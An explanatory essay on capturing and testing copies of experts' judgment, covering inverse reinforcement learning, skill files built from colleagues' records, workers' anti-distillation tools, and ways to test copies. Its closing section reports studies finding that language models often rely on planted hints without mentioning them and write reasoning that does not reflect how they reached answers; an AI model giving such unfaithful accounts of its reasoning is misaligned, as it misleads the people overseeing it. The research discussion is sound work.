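(*P*ₑ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*ₑ)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

*P*ₑ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state if the expert chooses the action, and *P*ₐ is the same table for action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (*I* − *γP*ₑ)⁻¹*R* is the total reward expected from each state if the expert carries on from there. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those that action *a* would lead to.

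Many rewards satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the expert's action clearly better than the next best one. This is a reasonable guess, but the expert's behaviour doesn't show that it is right.

They also assumed that the expert chooses perfectly. Real experts have habits and blind spots, but dropping the assumption makes the problem worse, because different combinations of a goal and a way of deciding can lead to the same choices. Suppose a factory engineer has picked contractors for three pump repairs, where each quote gives a price, the hours the pump will be out of service and the years the repair should last.

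| Job | Quote A | Quote B | Quote C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000, 6 hours, 5 years | £3,000, 12 hours, 8 years | None | A |
| 2 | £4,000, 10 hours, 6 years | £2,500, 5 hours, 4 years | None | B |
| 3 | £1,500, 4 hours, 6 years | £2,200, 7 hours, 3 years | None | A |
| New | £3,000, 7 hours, 4 years | £2,000, 6 hours, 3 years | £3,500, 5 hours, 7 years | Unknown |

At least three explanations fit all the past choices, and each predicts a different choice for the new job.

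| Goal | Way of deciding | Jobs 1 to 3 | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | Compares all the quotes | A, B, A | B |
| Get the longest-lasting repair | Discards any quote over 8 hours out of habit, then compares the rest | A, B, A | C |
| Keep the pump's stoppage under 8 hours | Reads the quotes in order and accepts the first that will do | A, B, A | A |

The explanations also imply different ways to improve on the engineer. If the goal was a long-lasting repair, the habit of discarding slow quotes led to the wrong choice in jobs 1 and 2, and a good successor would drop it. If the goal was to save money, a successor who dropped it would have wasted £2,500 on those two jobs.

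Even a complete record of an expert's choices can't rule out some absurd explanations of them. An engineer who wants to spend as much as possible, but always picks the worst quote for that purpose, would choose the cheapest quote every time, just as a thrifty engineer would.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in 2018. Any behaviour fits any goal if we can assume anything about how the person makes decisions. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. We can always say that a person wants to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing and follow a fixed rule, and these explanations are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to describe both a real goal and a set of human failings.

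### What would settle it

People can still infer each other's goals, and do so every day with fair success. The theorem shows that they rely on assumptions that the behaviour itself does not supply, for instance that an engineer with 30 years in the job is not trying to waste money. Researchers often assume that experts choose good options more often than bad ones, with random lapses. This rules out an engineer who always picks the worst quote, but if the lapses are not random, a habit such as discarding slow quotes will look like a goal.

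This ambiguity remains despite the advances of 2024 to 2026 in learning from records, which concern how well a clone can reproduce an expert's behaviour in a given task. A thousand more jobs like the first three could fit all the explanations equally well. Language models might supply better assumptions, since they have learned from text what engineers usually care about, but a particular engineer may care about different things.

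New kinds of case are more informative than additional records. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that a researcher who can choose which tasks an expert performs can narrow down the reward much further than one who only watches a single task, provided the expert makes good decisions. The new job in the table would be enough to separate the three explanations if the engineer's choice followed one of them. A careful interviewer would use several such jobs and change the order of the quotes to see whether order matters.

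It would also help to watch how the engineer decides. Someone who accepts the first adequate quote will stop reading at A and never look at C, so a screen that reveals one quote at a time could show whether the engineer does this without relying on the engineer's memory. The interviewer can also ask for reasons. The answer may be wrong, as it was with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, but the interviewer can check a claim like "I'd never have a pump off for more than a shift" by offering a repair that takes 9 hours and lasts 20 years.

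## Language models that interview and imitate experts, 2022 to 2026

Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, language models have been able to do much of a knowledge engineer's work. They can question an expert, read ten years of emails and write up what they find. They can also apply those findings, because they follow instructions in ordinary English. MYCIN's builders had to turn each useful remark from a physician into a formal rule, but a language model can work from the remark itself.

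The drawback of this convenience is that language models fill gaps in an expert's account with what they have learned from other people's writing, whereas the rule-based programs that Doyle described left those gaps exposed. If an expert leaves out something important, the system will probably supply the textbook answer, which will read as smoothly as the rest.

### Where each method keeps the expertise

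Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one person's writings, as Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues did with the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the words the person wrote. The expertise is then spread across billions of weights, where nobody can find a single opinion and correct it. The method also depends on what the person chose to write. An engineer whose reports describe only finished repairs leaves little record of the repairs he considered and rejected.

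A retrieval system keeps the expert's words unchanged and searches them when someone has a question. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes such a system for energy companies, where many senior engineers are close to retirement. An interviewer records the expert in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and also has them think aloud while solving problems. A language model then extracts facts, decision rules, warning signs and lessons learned from the transcripts and the expert's old documents. The expert approves each item before it goes into a database, which represents items as lists of numbers that are similar when their meanings are similar. When an engineer types a question, the system finds the closest items, and a language model writes an answer that cites them.

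The citations let a reader check an answer against what the expert said. But the search finds passages that resemble the question, so it may miss the relevant passage if a new engineer doesn't know which detail to mention. Cervera has no results yet, and the proposal's figure of over 85% accuracy is a target. The main test would have the original expert rate a sample of the answers, so it has to happen before the expert leaves.

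Experts can also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, contains criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but developers also use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains models to produce high-scoring answers more often.

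Most people find it easier to grade an answer than to explain how they would have produced it, so rubrics may draw out knowledge that interviews miss. A rubric score is a weighted sum, much like the formulas Dawes studied, and it has the same weakness. An answer can meet every criterion and still overlook an unusual fact that should have decided the case.

A skill file is a text file of instructions and know-how for an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill, and reads the full instructions when it needs them for a task. Anthropic introduced the format in late 2025, and according to The World of Chinese (2026), Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs adopted it.

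| Method | What it stores | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Altered weights | Train again on different text |
| Retrieval | The expert's words, in searchable pieces | Add, edit or delete a piece |
| Rubrics | Grading criteria and, after training, altered weights | Rewrite the criteria and train again |
| Interviews by a language model | A transcript or written description | Put more questions to the expert, or edit the text |
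| Skill file | Written instructions | Edit the file |

Text is easier to inspect than a model's weights, but a working system also needs a model to interpret the text, and two models may apply the same instruction differently.

### From a colleague's messages to a skill file

The best-known tool for turning a person's records into a skill file is COLLEAGUE.SKILL. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said he had built it in under four hours, as Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*, reports. He meant it for occasions when a colleague has quit, "leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe how a later version works:

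1. The user names the colleague and supplies records such as chat logs, emails, design documents, code-review comments and screenshots.
2. The program converts these into a common format and saves them in a folder on the user's computer.
3. A language model reads the records with two sets of instructions. One set extracts a capability track, which covers the colleague's working methods, technical standards, rules of thumb and lessons from past work. The other extracts a behaviour track, which covers how the colleague writes and deals with people.
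4. The program writes each track to its own file, which the user can read and edit.
5. It combines the two into a skill that an agent can load. It also makes a separate skill from each track, so the user can have the colleague's standards without the colleague's manner.

An engineer's old review comments might yield an instruction to check who can log in, what input the program accepts and whether it exposes sensitive data before raising minor issues. An agent with this skill would review new code in that order.

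Users correct the skill by typing a complaint such as "he would not say that." If the complaint is about the work, the program rewrites the relevant section of the capability file. If it is about behaviour, the program adds an entry to a correction log, recording the situation, the wrong response and the right one. Either way, it saves the old version first so the user can restore it.

Ripple-down rules also grew through corrections made on particular cases, but they protected the cases the expert had already approved. COLLEAGUE.SKILL replaces the old section with the new one, and Zhou and colleagues leave to future studies the question of whether corrections improve a skill without making it worse elsewhere. The log entry has no field for the reason behind a correction. Because the tool is meant for imitating people who have left, someone other than the expert will often make corrections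 such as "he would not say that." Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build in the editor's bias.

One advantage of work records over interviews is that they can include the reason for a real decision, written when it was made. An engineer who messages a colleague that a change must wait will often say why, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to explain themselves to a stranger afterwards. But records mainly contain what people needed to tell each other. If a reviewer silently checks ten things and objects to one, the record omits the other nine.

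Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces the person it came from, or that it improves anyone's work. They suggest testing whether a skill catches the same problems in code as the engineer behind it, which would measure outcome agreement. By late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars (bookmarks) on its host site, GitHub, and its public gallery listed 215 skills. Zhou and colleagues present these figures as evidence of how widely people share the skills, not of their quality.

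Instead of replacing a human resources specialist who left, a gaming company in Shandong province trained a system on her chat logs, documents and working habits, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). The system now answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions.

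That is one person's opinion, not backed by a count of errors. But it would make sense if the records captured the routine part of her job, which a competent newcomer could have done anyway. The harder part might be noticing from an ordinary question about holiday pay that somebody is about to resign.

### What workers keep back

The specialist in Shandong had agreed to the copy and found it "kind of fun", but other workers have resisted. Chinese internet users call the copying of a colleague "distillation", after the technique of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Caixin Global (2026) reports that an "anti-distillation" tool appeared within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL's sudden popularity and that posts about the tool drew more than four million views.

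OpenSkillIndex's *anti-distill-skill-sanitizer* describes how one such tool works. The worker gives it the skill file that the company has demanded. The tool separates generic material from hard-won, specific knowledge, then replaces the specific knowledge with statements that are correct but useless. It produces a diluted file to hand in and a private one with everything it removed. Zhou and colleagues include the GitHub account that published the tool among the contributors they thank.

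An accounts clerk's file might contain this instruction: "If the payment queue stalls on the last working day of the month, don't restart it, because the bank's file is late and a restart pays everyone twice." The diluted version might read: "Monitor the payment queue closely at month end and follow the restart procedure with care." The second version omits the condition, the exception and the reason, which are the parts somebody without the clerk's experience would need, but a manager would see nothing wrong with it.

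Caixin Global describes a more selective tool, "keep-a-hand.skill", which helps workers identify their hardest-to-replace skills, such as critical judgment, and withhold them while handing over standard procedures. Even COLLEAGUE.SKILL's own gallery includes a template, *本科生科研组反蒸馏.skill*, for students who are leaving a research group and want to protect what they know from their supervisors. In *Anti-distill Skill*, kokimemo, who made an anti-distillation tool, objects that companies turn workers' years of lessons and intuitive judgment into company property and make the workers replaceable.

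Most research on elicitation has assumed that experts want to help but cannot put what they know into words. An expert may also have a reason to withhold knowledge, as Collins had already found among the laser builders, and the interviewer cannot see what is missing. Someone who knows the job as well as the expert could spot the gap, but an organisation with such a person has less need of a record of the expert's judgment.

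Testing the file on held-out cases would help a little. If an agent using it handles routine cases as the worker did but fails on difficult ones, the file is probably missing something. The test cannot show whether the worker hid it, forgot it or never knew it consciously, and each calls for a different remedy. A better interview might recover a forgotten step, but it will not do much to persuade a worker who is withholding knowledge for fear of losing their job.

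Employers can try to record workers' behaviour instead of asking them to explain what they know. Caixin Global reports that Meta began collecting employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, and that employees called the programme an "employee data extraction factory". Such records are harder for workers to water down than a document, but they contain actions without reasons, and people who know about the recording can change how they work. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that workers have also begun to withhold expertise from one another in case it ends up training AI. A company may then lose the knowledge that colleagues pass on to each other as well as the written record.

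Changing the expert's incentives seems more promising. Some of the specialists Caixin Global cites want workers to receive "data dividends", a share of the value that their extracted skills produce. Cervera recommends a licensing agreement, signed before the first interview, that settles who owns the knowledge. Experts who are already leaving also have less to lose by being candid than those whose jobs depend on staying hard to replace. While still employed, they can try the copy on real work and correct it. An engineer at the Chinese technology company Baidu built his own AI replacement before he left, and retiring specialists such as Campbell's Aldo Cimino were in a similar position.

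### Guidance from 320 tutoring conversations

If experts cannot or will not explain themselves, a language model might work out their methods from what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). Their data came from Rose Wang and colleagues, who had collected 700 short exchanges between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake and was paired with the original novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

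In one exchange, the child was asked how many cookies Mike had left after eating three of his four, and answered ten. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point for responding. The expert also praised it, then proposed drawing the four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

Wang's team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and condensed their accounts into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options, such as "careless" for the error or "provide a hint" for the strategy.

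Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and prompted it to extract the thinking process of expert teachers. A typical result had eight steps, which told the tutor to identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check the child's understanding and end with praise. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write guidance without seeing any exchanges, and write three-step guidance from the exchanges to match the interviews.

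Two experiments tested the guidance. In the first, GPT-4o used each version to reply to mistakes in 122 exchanges that had not been used to write it, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each wrote five replies, most of them after reading one version of the guidance. The scores for usefulness and caring measured the gap between each novice and the expert who had answered the same child.

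| Guidance | GPT-4o's improvement over no guidance | Novices' gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| The same, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o scored 0.25 points higher with the guidance from the exchanges than with the guidance from the interviews. The guidance from the exchanges also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by a further 0.52 points, and novices who read it scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues interpret this as supporting Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, and as offering a way around the problem.

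The improvement was mostly in warmth. Among the novices, the guidance from the exchanges scored 0.82 points higher for caring than the guidance from the interviews, but the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The second step in the exchange guidance is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with it opened with a phrase such as "Great job". Wang's team listed encouragement as one option among many in the interview version, so the four experts had mentioned it. A clearer write-up of the same interviews might have closed much of the gap, so the result is as much evidence about presentation as about what experts can articulate.

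A larger doubt is that the scale probably doesn't measure much of what makes the teachers expert, because it barely separates them from an unguided model. The published differences put the experts only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o with no guidance, while GPT-4o with the best guidance scored 0.68 points above the experts. The guided system may have written better replies than the teachers did, but if it scored that far above them, it wasn't imitating them exactly.

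GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of eight experienced tutors, who rated 40 of the replies. Agreement was weaker for usefulness (0.54), which is closer to the expertise in question, than for caring (0.79). Forty replies are also too few to confirm a quarter-point difference between two kinds of guidance.

Cho and colleagues checked in several ways whether the model had learned anything specific from the teachers. A college website's general tips on correcting students scored about as well overall as the guidance from the exchanges. The tips scored higher on caring but 0.40 points lower on usefulness, and a second set of general tips scored 0.60 points lower on usefulness. These usefulness gaps are the study's best sign that the guidance contained something particular to teaching mathematics.

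That something may have come from the model's general training instead of from the experts. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, guidance from the exchanges again beat the interviews, but it was not significantly better than guidance the same models had written without seeing the exchanges. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from any guidance and scored below the experts. As models improve, it may become harder to tell whether their guidance comes from a particular expert or from textbook knowledge in their training.

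A researcher would have to compare the system's choices with an expert's to find out whether the guidance captured the teachers' judgment. For the child with the cookies, the expert chose a drawing over an explanation or a question. The eight steps include an example, a question and an explanation, but the tutor must still work out which one this child needs. A system that made the same choice as the expert on most new mistakes would have outcome agreement. A researcher could test process fidelity by altering one detail, such as making the child older or the error more careless, and checking whether the expert and the system changed their replies in the same way.

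### Interviewing simulated employees

Language models can also conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that interviews employees to find out what a company's data tables mean. It begins near the bottom of the hierarchy to avoid bothering managers. After each answer, it rewrites its description of the table, scores it out of 10, lists what is missing and uses the list to write its next question. If an employee mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

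The team tested the agent in 864 simulated companies with 20 to 200 employees, all played by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One employee started with complete knowledge of a table, and the team used a formula from epidemiology to model how pieces of that knowledge spread through the company. The agent achieved what Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall in 820 of the companies, or 94.9%, often without reaching the employee who started with the complete table.

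The 94.9% figure measures only whether the final description mentioned every column in the table. The agent had the column names from the start, so the figure mainly shows that it did not omit any. The descriptions matched the original's wording poorly, averaging 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a language model gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness. The agent's average score for its own work fell from 7.4 to 6.7 when it could see the original.

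The simulation also left out what makes experts hard to interview, because each simulated employee had its knowledge written out in its instructions and needed only the right question to repeat it. This resembles the easier part of Collins's relational tacit knowledge, the things people could say but have had no occasion to. Large companies do struggle to find out who knows what, and an agent that can question 200 people could be very useful for that. But a firefighter who says he has never made a decision, or a clerk who is holding something back, needs a different kind of interview. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the agent on real employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work, and report better documentation so far but give no figures.

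### Expert twins

Some researchers want to model the expert's reasoning directly and call the result a twin, after the "digital twins" that engineers use to mirror machines. For *AI Expert Twin*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) are working with Tiecheng Zhang, a master jade carver whose pieces include the jade-inlaid gold medal of the Beijing Olympics. They interviewed him and recorded how he designs, carves and teaches apprentices.

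They plan to divide these recordings into episodes and describe each one in three layers. The procedural layer contains what he does, such as choosing a tool. The semantic layer contains what he knows about stones, motifs and techniques. The decision layer contains the cues and rules of thumb he uses to judge whether to continue, pause or change the design. For instance, a tutoring program could tell a learner to slow down when the stone's resistance changes, because the change can mean a higher risk of fracture. They would also represent his temperament with five numbers, including one for his appetite for risk and one for his preference for tradition over innovation.

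The design keeps strategy and reasons separate from actions, as Clancey had wanted for MYCIN. Learners could also compare twins of different carvers, which guards against treating one master's way as the only right one. So far, Yuan, Chen and colleagues have a plan and some recordings. They have not yet completed a twin, tried a tutor with learners or checked the model with experts.

*Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026), a companion argument, explains why they want more than recordings of behaviour. It argues that experts interpret a situation through competing commitments, such as efficiency and craftsmanship, and gradually settle on stable priorities that guide what they do. Two experts can therefore act alike for different reasons, so their actions alone do not show how they think. Hoffman's two formulas and the engineer's three pump repairs led to much the same conclusion.

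Commitments and temperament may not be the right things to put in the model. Five numbers for a carver's personality could fit his past choices as loosely as a formula with the wrong weights, and his description of himself as cautious might be no more accurate than Psychologist D's account of looking for patterns. Zhang could help settle this by judging stones that a cautious carver and a bold one would cut differently, before the researchers show him what his twin would do.

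## Testing whether a copy judges as the expert would, 2023 to 2026

One way to test a copy is to see whether people who know the expert's work can tell its answers from the expert's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tried this with the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, collected four answers from the model to each question, and asked participants to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

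Twenty-five specialists in Dennett's work picked his own answer from among the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%. On two questions, one about robots and one about free will, the specialists chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. In *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), Strasser concludes that readers can no longer reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

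The model was less convincing than the 51% figure suggests. The specialists' wrong choices were spread across four machine answers per question, so on average they mistook each one for Dennett's only about 12% of the time. Someone who consults a copy usually gets a single answer rather than the best of four.

A model can also pass as Dennett without judging as he would. Readers can go by vocabulary, tone and favourite examples, and the first names "Dave" and "Jerry" showed them that some answers were the model's. An answer could reject a position Dennett held and still pass because it sounded like him, or reach his conclusion and fail because of a name. The three researchers warned that the model's answers did not reliably represent his views.

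### Knowledge, persona and judgment

Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, distinguishes three things that a file about an expert might give an AI agent. With knowledge access, the agent can report what the expert has said. With a recognisable persona, its answers sound like the expert. With judgment transfer, it decides as the expert would. The Dennett study tested only persona.

MIMEO is a program that writes a skill file from a person's public work. It searches for essays, talks, interviews and other material under the person's name and keeps about 25 sources. It extracts principles, rules of thumb and quotations from them and merges recurring ideas. It then deletes any quotation it cannot match to the text of a source. This check removed 13.2% of the quotations in eight logged runs. When Kassis switched it off, 2 of the 36 quotations in the finished files were invented sentences attributed to living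 people. With the check on, none of the 34 quotations was invented, although one file credited a real quotation to the wrong source.

Kassis tested files on four AI researchers (Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean) with an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. He compared the files with three alternatives: no file, a one-line instruction to approach every task as the expert would, and a profile of similar length that a language model had written from memory. Some tests also included a plain keyword search of the same sources. Language models graded all the answers. In the table, a range covers the results from different graders, and a single figure comes from the main grader.

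| Test | No file | One-line persona | Profile from memory | Keyword search | MIMEO file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure questions answered, out of 20 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 20 |
| Obscure questions answered with the wrong position | 0 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Expert identified from answers to open questions (chance is 25%) | – | 67–83% | 71–96% | – | 63–92% |
| The same, with background material added | – | 42–67% | 54–83% | – | 50–63% |
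| Planted faults found in engineering tasks | 97% | 96% | 97% | – | 96% |
| Right decision in 16 new scenarios | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% |

Kassis notes that the design almost guaranteed the perfect score on obscure questions, because he wrote them from material in the files and 19 of the 20 asked for a particular quotation or phrase. Keyword search answered 15 to 17 correctly, depending on the grader, while no condition without sources got more than 10. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the sources, and 20 questions are too few to show whether a finished file is better than a search.

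The files had a clearer advantage over the profiles written from memory, which sometimes led the agent to state the wrong position. Asked what Kaiming He had called the most important discovery of deep learning, the agent with either kind of ungrounded persona answered residual connections, the technique that made him famous. His actual answer was the transferability of deep representations, meaning that what a network learns on one task helps with others. On questions like this, the agent without a file either got the answer right or did not commit itself. Telling a model to be a particular expert can thus lead it to answer from the expert's reputation when it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know.

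The persona was strongest when the agent had the least material to work with. Judges could usually identify the expert from answers to short open requests, such as one for a research agenda, and the profiles written from memory were at least as recognisable as MIMEO's. When Kassis added about 7,000 characters of background material to the same requests, the identification rate fell by roughly 20 percentage points. On engineering tasks that came with code and data, judges identified the expert behind the MIMEO file 25% to 31% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

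Kassis tested judgment with four engineering tasks, such as reviewing a program that trains a neural network, and 16 new scenarios. The tasks contained 21 planted faults in total. Each scenario required a decision based on one of the expert's principles but did not name the expert. In one, a 100-layer network was failing, and the agent had to choose between tuning it further and redesigning it around residual connections. The agent made the right decision almost every time without any file, so the files could hardly improve its results. Kassis concludes that the results are evidence neither for nor against judgment transfer.

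Kassis also had four AI judges, each from a different developer, compare 112 pairs of answers and choose the one that better reflected the expert's principles and way of reasoning. Two judges significantly preferred answers produced without sources to those produced with MIMEO's files, and the other two showed no clear preference. Kassis suggests that a judge compares each answer with its own memory of the expert, so an answer drawn from the same kind of memory looks more faithful, but he has not shown that this is the cause. No human who knew the four experts' work took part in the grading, so nobody could say which judges were right. There is a similar doubt about the tutoring replies in the study by Cho and colleagues, which were also graded by AI.

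A copy can also fail because the agent does not consult it. In most of these experiments, the file was always in front of the agent. When Kassis installed the files as ordinary skills, the agent opened them in only 5 of 16 runs and never opened Sutton's. A test should therefore run the copy the way people will use it.

### Cases where the expert departs from the usual answer

Kassis recommends that the next test use decisions on which the expert's documented view differs from the model's default. Overall agreement can hide how a copy does on these cases. Suppose a bank has 300 held-out loan applications that a retiring loan officer decided, and a language model with no information about her makes the same decision on 270. A copy that learned nothing from her would still agree with her 90% of the time. A copy that matched her on those 270 and on 24 of the other 30 would score 98%, only eight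 points higher, even though it reproduced 80% of the decisions on which she differs from the model.

The bank should therefore report results for the 30 unusual decisions separately. It should also count how many of the 270 ordinary decisions the copy now gets wrong, because a file that exaggerates her habits could make the copy depart from the usual answer too often.

Some of the 30 will be slips. To find them, the bank can show her the applications again some weeks later, mixed with others and without her original decisions, and keep only the ones she decides the same way. The held-out cases should also be more recent than everything that went into the copy. Otherwise, an email in the source material may mention a decision the copy is supposed to work out.

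### Changing one cue at a time

A copy can reproduce even the expert's unusual decisions for the wrong reason, because several ways of deciding can fit the same past choices. Matched cases, which are identical except for one cue, help to tell these ways apart. The table shows two imaginary copies of the loan officer.

| Application | Officer | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A café with sales of £200,000 a year paid two suppliers late while its owner was in hospital | Lend | Lend | Lend |
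| The same café, but the owner was well | Refuse | Refuse | Lend |
| The original café, but with sales of £170,000 | Lend | Lend | Refuse |
| The original café, but a flood caused the late payments, not illness | Lend | Refuse | Lend |

Both copies match the officer on the original application. The changes show that Copy B goes by sales and ignores late payments, which is also why it gets the flood case right. Copy A has learned that a hospital stay excuses late payment, but not the officer's reason, which is that the cause was outside the owner's control and is now over. The flood case reveals this because her reason applies even though no hospital is involved.

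The expert's stated reasons may be wrong, but they suggest which cues to change. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes the same kind of test for a model's written reasoning. The tester alters the factors described as decisive in that reasoning and checks whether the model's decision changes as the reasoning implies. A copy could pass this test while using different cues from the officer, so she needs to judge the altered cases too.

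Testing every combination of cues soon becomes impractical. An application with ten yes-or-no cues has 1,024 possible combinations, but it needs only ten altered versions if the tester changes one cue at a time. That method can miss cues that matter only together. For example, the officer might accept illness as an excuse only if nobody else could have run the café. Testing all 45 pairs of cues is manageable for one application, and the officer can point out which pairs are worth trying.

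Another limit of matched cases is that they test only the cues somebody thought to change, so it helps to find out what the expert and the copy notice on their own. For copies based on interviews or observation, Kassis proposes holding out later cases and comparing which cues the expert and the copy notice, when they stop, and what they choose.

The bank could give the officer and the copy an applicant's whole file, including many irrelevant documents, and have each list what stood out before deciding. It could instead hide the documents and record which ones each opens. The second method depends less on the officer's memory of what she looked at, but it may change how a language model works, because a model normally receives all the documents at once.

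### Comparing mistakes

Two people who are usually right will usually agree, even if they reason differently. Their mistakes are often better evidence of whether they reason alike. Suppose a radiologist and her copy each decide whether 300 X-rays show a broken bone, and later scans show that each was right about 270 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong about three X-rays on average (300 × 0.1 × 0.1) and would agree on 246, or 82%. That much agreement would therefore be no evidence that the copy reasons as she does.

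Now suppose they were both wrong about 21 of the same X-rays. They would agree on 282, or 94%, although neither would be any more accurate than before. With only two possible answers, a statistic such as kappa expresses how far the agreement exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here *κ* is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 0 would mean unrelated mistakes.

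Shared mistakes suggest shared cues, as they did when novice chick sexers began to struggle with the same pictures as the professionals. But the 21 X-rays might fool anybody. The hospital can check this by having a second radiologist, or a model with no information about the first, read the same set. If either shares as many mistakes with her as the copy does, the copy's mistakes are not evidence that it has learned her way of reading X-rays.

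This comparison requires outcomes, which many fields lack. A hospital may prefer a system that does not repeat the expert's mistakes, but it would then have to justify the system by its accuracy rather than its resemblance to her.

### How many cases are enough

A copy that agrees with its expert on all 300 held-out cases has done well, but it may still disagree on others. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit. In an office that handles 10,000 cases a year, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 100 disagreements a year.

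The 1% is also an average over the kinds of case in the sample. Just as policy capturing is likely to miss a rare cue, the test is likely to miss a rare situation. One that arises once in 1,000 cases has only a 26% chance of appearing among the 300 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), yet the office would meet it about ten times a year. The test would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including it at least once, which would take 500 hours of the expert's time at ten minutes per case.

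Writing the rare cases deliberately takes much less work. The expert, colleagues and people in neighbouring jobs can list unusual situations they have met or worried about, and the expert can decide a few versions of each. The results belong in a separate table, because the copy's score on rare cases does not show how often it will be wrong in an ordinary week. Estimating that still requires the 300 random cases. Neither set protects against a rare situation that nobody has met or imagined.

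### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers evidence that earlier copies did not. A tester could compare this text, called a chain of thought, with the expert's explanation, but only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a model's reasoning as faithful when the question shapes the written reasoning and the written reasoning determines the answer. The reasoning is unfaithful when information also passes directly from the question to the answer. The paper calls written reasoning sufficient if it contains what someone would need to reach the answer, and necessary if the model uses it, so a good excuse made up afterwards is sufficient but not necessary.

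*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several simple tests:

- Have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer is the same, it may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the model relies on the reasoning, the answer should often change.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was unnecessary.

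*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 planted hints in prompts and found that models often based their answers on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning is also common in ordinary use, without planted hints.

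*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two groups who found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is more reassuring for difficult calculations than for copies of experts. Much expert judgment is quick recognition, and a capable model can probably decide a routine loan application without writing anything down. Its stated reasons would then be least trustworthy on routine cases, which make up most of the job.

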